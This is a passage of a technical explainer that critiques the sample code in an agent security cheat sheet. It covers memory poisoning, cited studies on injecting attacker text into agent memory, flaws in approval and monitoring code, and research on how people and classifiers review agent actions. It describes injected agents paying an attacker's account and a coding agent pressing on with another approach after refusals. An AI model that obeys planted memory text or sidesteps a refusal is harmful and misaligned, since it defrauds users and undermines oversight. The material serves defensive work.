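When the agent writes an entry, the class cuts it to 5,000 characters and redacts US social security numbers, 16-digit card numbers, passwords and API keys. It then calls the undefined function for removing injection attempts, though the results for detectors suggest that no version of that function would be reliable. Finally, the class adds the time, the user's ID and a checksum, a short code that would no longer match if someone changed the text.

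Each user has a separate memory of up to 100 entries. The class keeps them in an ordinary Python list, which disappears when the program stops, so a developer who wants longer-lasting memory has to add a database. The class also takes an `encryption_key` but uses it only for the checksum, so the entries stay unencrypted.

At retrieval, the class drops entries that are more than 24 hours old or have a wrong checksum, and returns the text of all the others, whether or not they are relevant to the current request. A full memory could therefore add 500,000 characters to the context, and a false entry reaches the model at every retrieval until it expires.

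### A false bank detail

Suppose an agent handles invoices for a company that buys from a supplier called Northfield Paper. The agent summarizes an email that appears to come from Northfield and announces a new bank account, which actually belongs to an attacker. The agent saves a note giving Northfield's new account number. The class leaves the number in place because international account numbers begin with letters and don't match the pattern for card numbers. A filter for attack phrases also misses the note because the note contains no instruction.

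At 9:00 on Tuesday, the user asks the agent to prepare a payment for Northfield's latest invoice. The note is 23 hours old and its checksum matches, so the class returns it, and the agent fills in the attacker's account number. The class passes only the note's text to the model, so the model cannot tell that the number came from an unverified email.

Separating memory by user doesn't help here, because the same user received the email and asked for the payment. Expiry would have removed the note by Wednesday, but if the agent also saves a record of Tuesday's payment, the false account number lasts another day. Such a short limit also deletes useful preferences and facts, so many developers will want to lengthen it.

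The payment software could stop the fraud by accepting account numbers only from the company's supplier register. A person approving the payment could also stop it, but only by checking the number against a source other than the agent's memory.

### What the checksum proves

A matching checksum is evidence that nobody changed the text after the agent saved it. The false note passes this check because it was already false when the agent saved it in the normal way.

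The checksum also doesn't fully protect against tampering. The class joins the content, the user's ID and the secret key, hashes them with SHA-256, and keeps the first 16 characters of the result, but it leaves out the timestamp. Someone who can edit the database but doesn't know the key can't rewrite the note undetected, but can stop it from ever expiring by giving it a new date every day.

Another flaw is that nothing separates the content from the user's ID. The content "limit 50" for user 17 and the content "limit 501" for user 7 both become "limit 5017", so they have the same checksum if the two users share a key.

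The standard tool for this job is HMAC, a keyed integrity code that combines a secret key with the data in two rounds of hashing. A developer can compute it over the whole entry:

```
entry = {"id": 812, "user_id": "17", "type": "supplier_note",
         "timestamp": "2026-06-29T10:00:00",
         "source": "email", "content": "..."}
data = json.dumps(entry, sort_keys=True).encode()
code = hmac.new(key, data, hashlib.sha256).hexdigest()
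```

Now a change to the date, the owner or any other field makes the code invalid, and the field names keep the values apart. The software would still need a separate log to detect whether someone had deleted an entry or restored an old one.

HMAC would also give the false note a valid code, but the added `source` field can help limit what the note can do. Ordinary code can refuse to make a payment to an account number whose source is an email. The software has to fill in this field itself, because a hijacked model could label the email as a company record. When the agent builds a new memory from old ones, the new entry also has to inherit the least trusted source among them. Otherwise, Tuesday's payment record would make the attacker's number look like the company's own data. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) cites MemLineage, a system that uses a memory's lineage to enforce rules.

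### Experiments on memory poisoning

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can poison an agent's memory without direct access to the database. The attack, MINJA, targets agents that keep one memory for all users. From an ordinary account, the attacker asks questions that lead the agent to save false records, such as a record that one patient's data is now under another patient's ID. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves those records as examples and looks up the wrong patient.

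The researchers tested medical, shopping and question-answering agents based on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of attempts to plant a record succeeded, and the agents then followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of the victims' queries. That second rate ranged from 57% on one medical database to 99% for a shopping agent. Harmless records sometimes made the attack less effective. In a smaller test on the same medical database, the success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% in the other two settings.

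Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to screen the queries. With a prompt written for the medical attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one medical database but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a general prompt, it caught 53 of the shopping queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on that medical database. Separating memory by user, as the sheet recommends, would be more effective because the attack needs a shared memory, though an attacker could get around it by taking over the victim's account. Making records expire would help little, because the attacker can plant them just before the victim's query.

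Later work questions how realistic this setup is. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the original conditions as largely idealized. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) objects that earlier attacks assumed access to the memory store or to the agent itself, which would require the user's credentials.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption. The attacker controls only one tool result, such as the text of an email. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, then does ordinary tasks in new sessions, using one of five existing memory systems. In 93 runs with tasks from a single area, such as banking or travel, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 15–46% of runs, depending on the memory system. When the researchers tuned the text to each system, the range rose to 30–71%.

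Most of the five systems tested stored the untuned text almost every time, and they differed mainly in how often they retrieved it. A-MEM, which searches notes from past sessions, retrieved it in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti, which returns short facts about how things are related, retrieved it in 33%. The sheet's class was not tested, but it returns every unexpired entry, so it would retrieve the text more often than either for the first 24 hours.

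The tuned text could also take effect after the session in which the agent first read it. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the text in only 4% of runs during that first session, but in 30% of runs later. With another system, Mem0, the figures were 10% and 40%. A developer who tests only the first session would miss most of these failures.

Yang and colleagues also found that the agent often saved new entries containing the attacker's text, as with the payment record in the Northfield example, so deleting the original entry would leave the copies in place. In a harder test, they first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation. One system, Letta, then showed no later effects, but with another, Memora, at least one later session still went wrong in 45% of runs.

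The study leaves defenses to future work, and the evidence from other papers is discouraging. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) concludes that existing injection defenses only partly cover memory poisoning. *MemPoison* (2026) tested checks that, like the sheet's, run when the agent saves an entry, and found that they performed much worse when attacks went beyond simple false entries. For example, some entries are harmless alone and cause damage only when the agent retrieves them together.

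### Signed messages between agents

The sheet's sample code for multi-agent systems signs each message, which shows who sent it but not that its content is safe. If a hijacked agent copies an attacker's instruction into a message, as happened in the tests of CaMeL, the signature will still be valid. The signature also doesn't cover the timestamp, so someone who intercepts a message could change the timestamp and resend it after the sample's five-minute limit.

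## Human approval and monitoring

Some harmful actions, such as the payment to the false Northfield account, can pass all the sheet's automatic checks. The sheet's next defense is to have a person review such an action before it runs. Its monitoring advice covers what the software should record and watch for.

### The approval flow

When the model proposes a tool call, the software looks up the tool's risk level. If the level is at or below a threshold, the call runs immediately. Otherwise the software queues the call and shows a person a preview with the tool's name, its parameters, the risk level and the agent's explanation. The person accepts or rejects the call, and the software records the decision. The *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* also recommends letting users interrupt the agent and roll back its actions, but its sample code only goes as far as the preview.

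The sample code has four risk levels. Searching documents is low risk, writing a file is medium, sending an email is high and transferring funds is critical. The level depends only on the tool's name, so reading a lunch menu and reading a file of customer records are both low risk. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that reading sensitive data may lead to an irreversible disclosure even when it changes nothing in a system. A developer could have the code also check the parameters and raise the level when a path leads to customer records.

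### A sorting error in the approval sample

The sample decides whether to skip human review with one comparison:

```
if risk_level.value <= self.auto_approve_threshold.value:
```

The risk levels are strings, which Python compares alphabetically, in the order "critical", "high", "low", "medium". The default threshold is "low", so the code automatically runs any action whose level comes earlier in the alphabet. A fund transfer is "critical", so it runs without anyone seeing a preview, while a file write is "medium" and waits for a person. A tool missing from the lookup table gets the level "high", so unknown tools also run automatically, even though that default looks cautious.

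Changing the threshold doesn't help. "Critical" comes first in the alphabet, so critical actions run automatically at every setting. The fix is to number the levels from 1 (low) to 4 (critical):

| Proposed action | Risk level | Sample as printed | With numbered levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search documents, read a file | Low | Runs | Runs |
| Write a file | Medium | Waits | Waits |
| Send an email, run code | High | Runs | Waits |
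| Use an unknown tool | High (default) | Runs | Waits |
| Delete from a database, transfer funds | Critical | Runs | Waits |

The preview function should also use the level's name instead of its value, because it converts the value to capitals, which fails for a number.

The error was still in the *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet* on 30 June 2026, and the March proposal to revise the sheet doesn't mention it. A developer would find it quickly by proposing one action at each level and checking which ones wait for approval.

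A separate confirmation sample would catch some of these calls if a developer used both samples. It blocks four named tools, including the one for email, until the user confirms. But its list leaves out `transfer_funds` and `database_delete`, so those two tools would still run without approval.

### Tying an approval to one action

The confirmation sample checks a single flag, `user_confirmed`, which does not record which action the user approved. If the user approves an email to a colleague, the software sets the flag. The agent can then delete a file or email a stranger in the same session, unless the developer has written code to clear the flag.

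The approval queue keeps only a display copy of the parameters, which may have sensitive values removed, and it has no function for running an approved action. A developer might work around this by asking the model to propose the call again, but the second call could differ from the one the person approved.

OWASP already has a rule for this in another setting. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, which covers operations such as bank transfers, calls it "What You See Is What You Sign": the user has to see and acknowledge the important details of the transaction being authorized. For an agent, the steps could be these:

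1. The agent's software sends the proposed call to a separate approval service, which stores the exact tool name and parameters.
2. The service builds the preview from that stored copy, so the reviewer doesn't depend on the agent's description.
3. If the reviewer accepts, the service signs a permit containing the tool, the parameters, the user, a unique number and an expiry time a few minutes away. The agent has no access to the signing key.
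4. The component that runs tools checks the signature and the expiry time, compares the permit with the call it is about to run, and confirms that nobody has used that number before. It marks the number as used and only then runs the call.

If a parameter is a file, the permit should also contain a hash of the file's contents. Otherwise the agent could change `report.csv` after the reviewer has approved sending it.

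*Agenra* (2026), a research language for writing agent permissions, includes permits of this kind and a proof that each allows at most one call. A permit is used up even if the tool fails. Otherwise, the agent could pay twice if a payment returned an error but had still gone through. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a similar separation of roles, in which reviewers use an approval application that holds the credentials for the underlying workflow.

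*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found that the OpenAI Agents SDK rejects a resumed run if the action's parameters have changed since approval, while some other agent frameworks don't tie the approval to the parameters. In several frameworks, approvals have no expiry or unique number, so restoring an earlier state of the run and resuming it can carry out the same action twice. Rollback, which the sheet recommends, therefore must not undo the record of which approvals have been used.

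Refusals need a clear scope as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who turned down several requests from a coding agent. The agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the developer couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. The researchers suggest separate options for rejecting one action and ruling out the whole approach.

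### How well people review requests

A permit guarantees that the software runs what the person approved, but the person may have approved it without reading it. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. These rates alone don't show that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

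Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study measured. In each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic was also making the case for its own automated alternative. Low stakes don't explain the decline, which is consistent with fatigue, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the fastest clickers.

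Independent work found better results, but not good ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and the problem is visible only to someone who knows how the agent made the file. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens:

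| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

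The cheat sheet's preview is closest to the second row. Adding the original instruction and the relevant history would probably help, though reviewers would take longer. The gain from the last step is uncertain because the margin of error includes zero. The volunteers may have been more alert than people at work, because half of what they saw was unsafe. In Anthropic's experiment, the dangerous command was a single prompt in a long series of ordinary ones, which is closer to a real attack.

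In the survey of 115 software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they have become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked properly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a fault the automatic checks didn't detect. They left 43 of 71 such faults unfixed, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The study tested how people review finished work, not how they approve actions, but it shows the misplaced trust that OWASP lists as ASI09. A visible failure made people more careful only briefly. They fixed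 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Fewer, better-chosen approvals

Reviewers have limited attention, so it makes sense to focus it on the actions that matter most. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public interface were irreversible. People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections will reflect taste in software design rather than safety concerns, but they show that users are reading the plans.

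Too many prompts can also lead users to stop reviewing an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in the script. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* notes that many developers run coding agents with automatic approval on.

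Experienced users may be replacing approval with monitoring and interruption. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let everything run automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. But users most often interrupted to supply technical information or because the agent was slow, so the increase is weak evidence that they are catching dangerous actions. Interrupting an agent also can't recall an email it has already sent.

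The main objection is that someone has to decide in advance which actions deserve a prompt. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They saw 40% fewer prompts but blocked only 39.6% of the excess actions (97 of 245).

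The rules themselves let few of those actions through. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess actions when prompted. Some of these actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and a user might have welcomed them. Yan also assigned the later recruits only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the comparison. Even so, asking less often did not make people more careful about the remaining prompts. A "never" rule is safer than an "ask" rule for actions that should not happen under any circumstances.

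### Automated review

Since August 2026, Claude Code on individual and team plans has by default sent most risky calls to a classifier instead of a person. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own commentary or the results its tools return. This keeps a hijacked agent's arguments for its action, and the text of an injected email, from reaching the classifier directly. If the classifier blocks three calls in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

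In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. The testers caught only 6 commands that it missed, so having both review every command would have raised the total to 943.

Automated review can also miss dangerous actions. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier version of its classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, while blocking 0.4% of ordinary ones. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The person who gave the instruction is better placed to judge what it was meant to allow.

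Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI goes further and argues that advisory checks, including review by a model, should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. So a company's payment software should enforce its own transfer limit, even if a classifier or a tired employee has approved a larger transfer. Automated review can then handle the many ordinary calls, leaving people with a few decisions and enough time to read them.

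Some review can rely on recorded facts. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which sources an agent used to make each file, so it can determine that `report.csv` contains raw invoice rows. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### What the monitoring sample checks

The cheat sheet's sample monitoring code sets five limits: 30 tool calls a minute, 5 failed calls, 1 injection attempt, 3 uses of sensitive data and $10 a session. Only the tool call limit has any effect. The code creates counters for failed calls and total cost but never increases them, and it has no counters for injection attempts or sensitive data. An agent stuck in a loop that makes 25 calls a minute at five cents each would spend $75 an hour without triggering a warning.

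Exceeding the call limit doesn't trigger an alert, because the cheat sheet's code logs an excessive rate as a "WARNING" and sends alerts only for events marked "CRITICAL". The code also ignores whole days when it measures elapsed time, so it treats a call from 24 hours and 30 seconds ago as 30 seconds old. Using Python's `total_seconds()` would fix the time calculation.

The monitor runs after each tool call, so it can report overspending but not prevent it. Enforcing a cost limit requires a check before each call to the model. If a session has spent $9.80 of its $10 budget and the next call could cost up to 50 cents, the software should pause and ask for a larger budget.

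The log itself is more useful. Each entry records the time, the user, the session, the tool, its parameters and whether the call succeeded. OpenAI's minimum list also includes the task, any approvals and policy decisions, and what the action changed. Without the approvals, an investigator can't tell whether a person approved a payment or the sorting error let it through. The sample also hides secrets only by field name, so a password in the body of an email would be logged in plain text.

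### After an action that cannot be undone

Rollback works for a file under version control or a database with a recent backup, if the copy exists before the agent acts. It can't recall an email or undo the disclosure of a customer list. After a leak like the one in the email example, the company can use a log to find out what was sent and to whom, and so which passwords to change and which customers to tell. Investigators can also use it to trace the message that carried the injection and any other sessions that read it. The log has to be stored where the agent can't edit it.

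Responders also have to distinguish stopping the agent from cancelling its access. OpenAI points out that ending a task may leave a login token valid at another service, while revoking the token doesn't stop work already under way. The log should therefore identify the credentials each call used, without storing the credentials themselves, so that responders know what to revoke.
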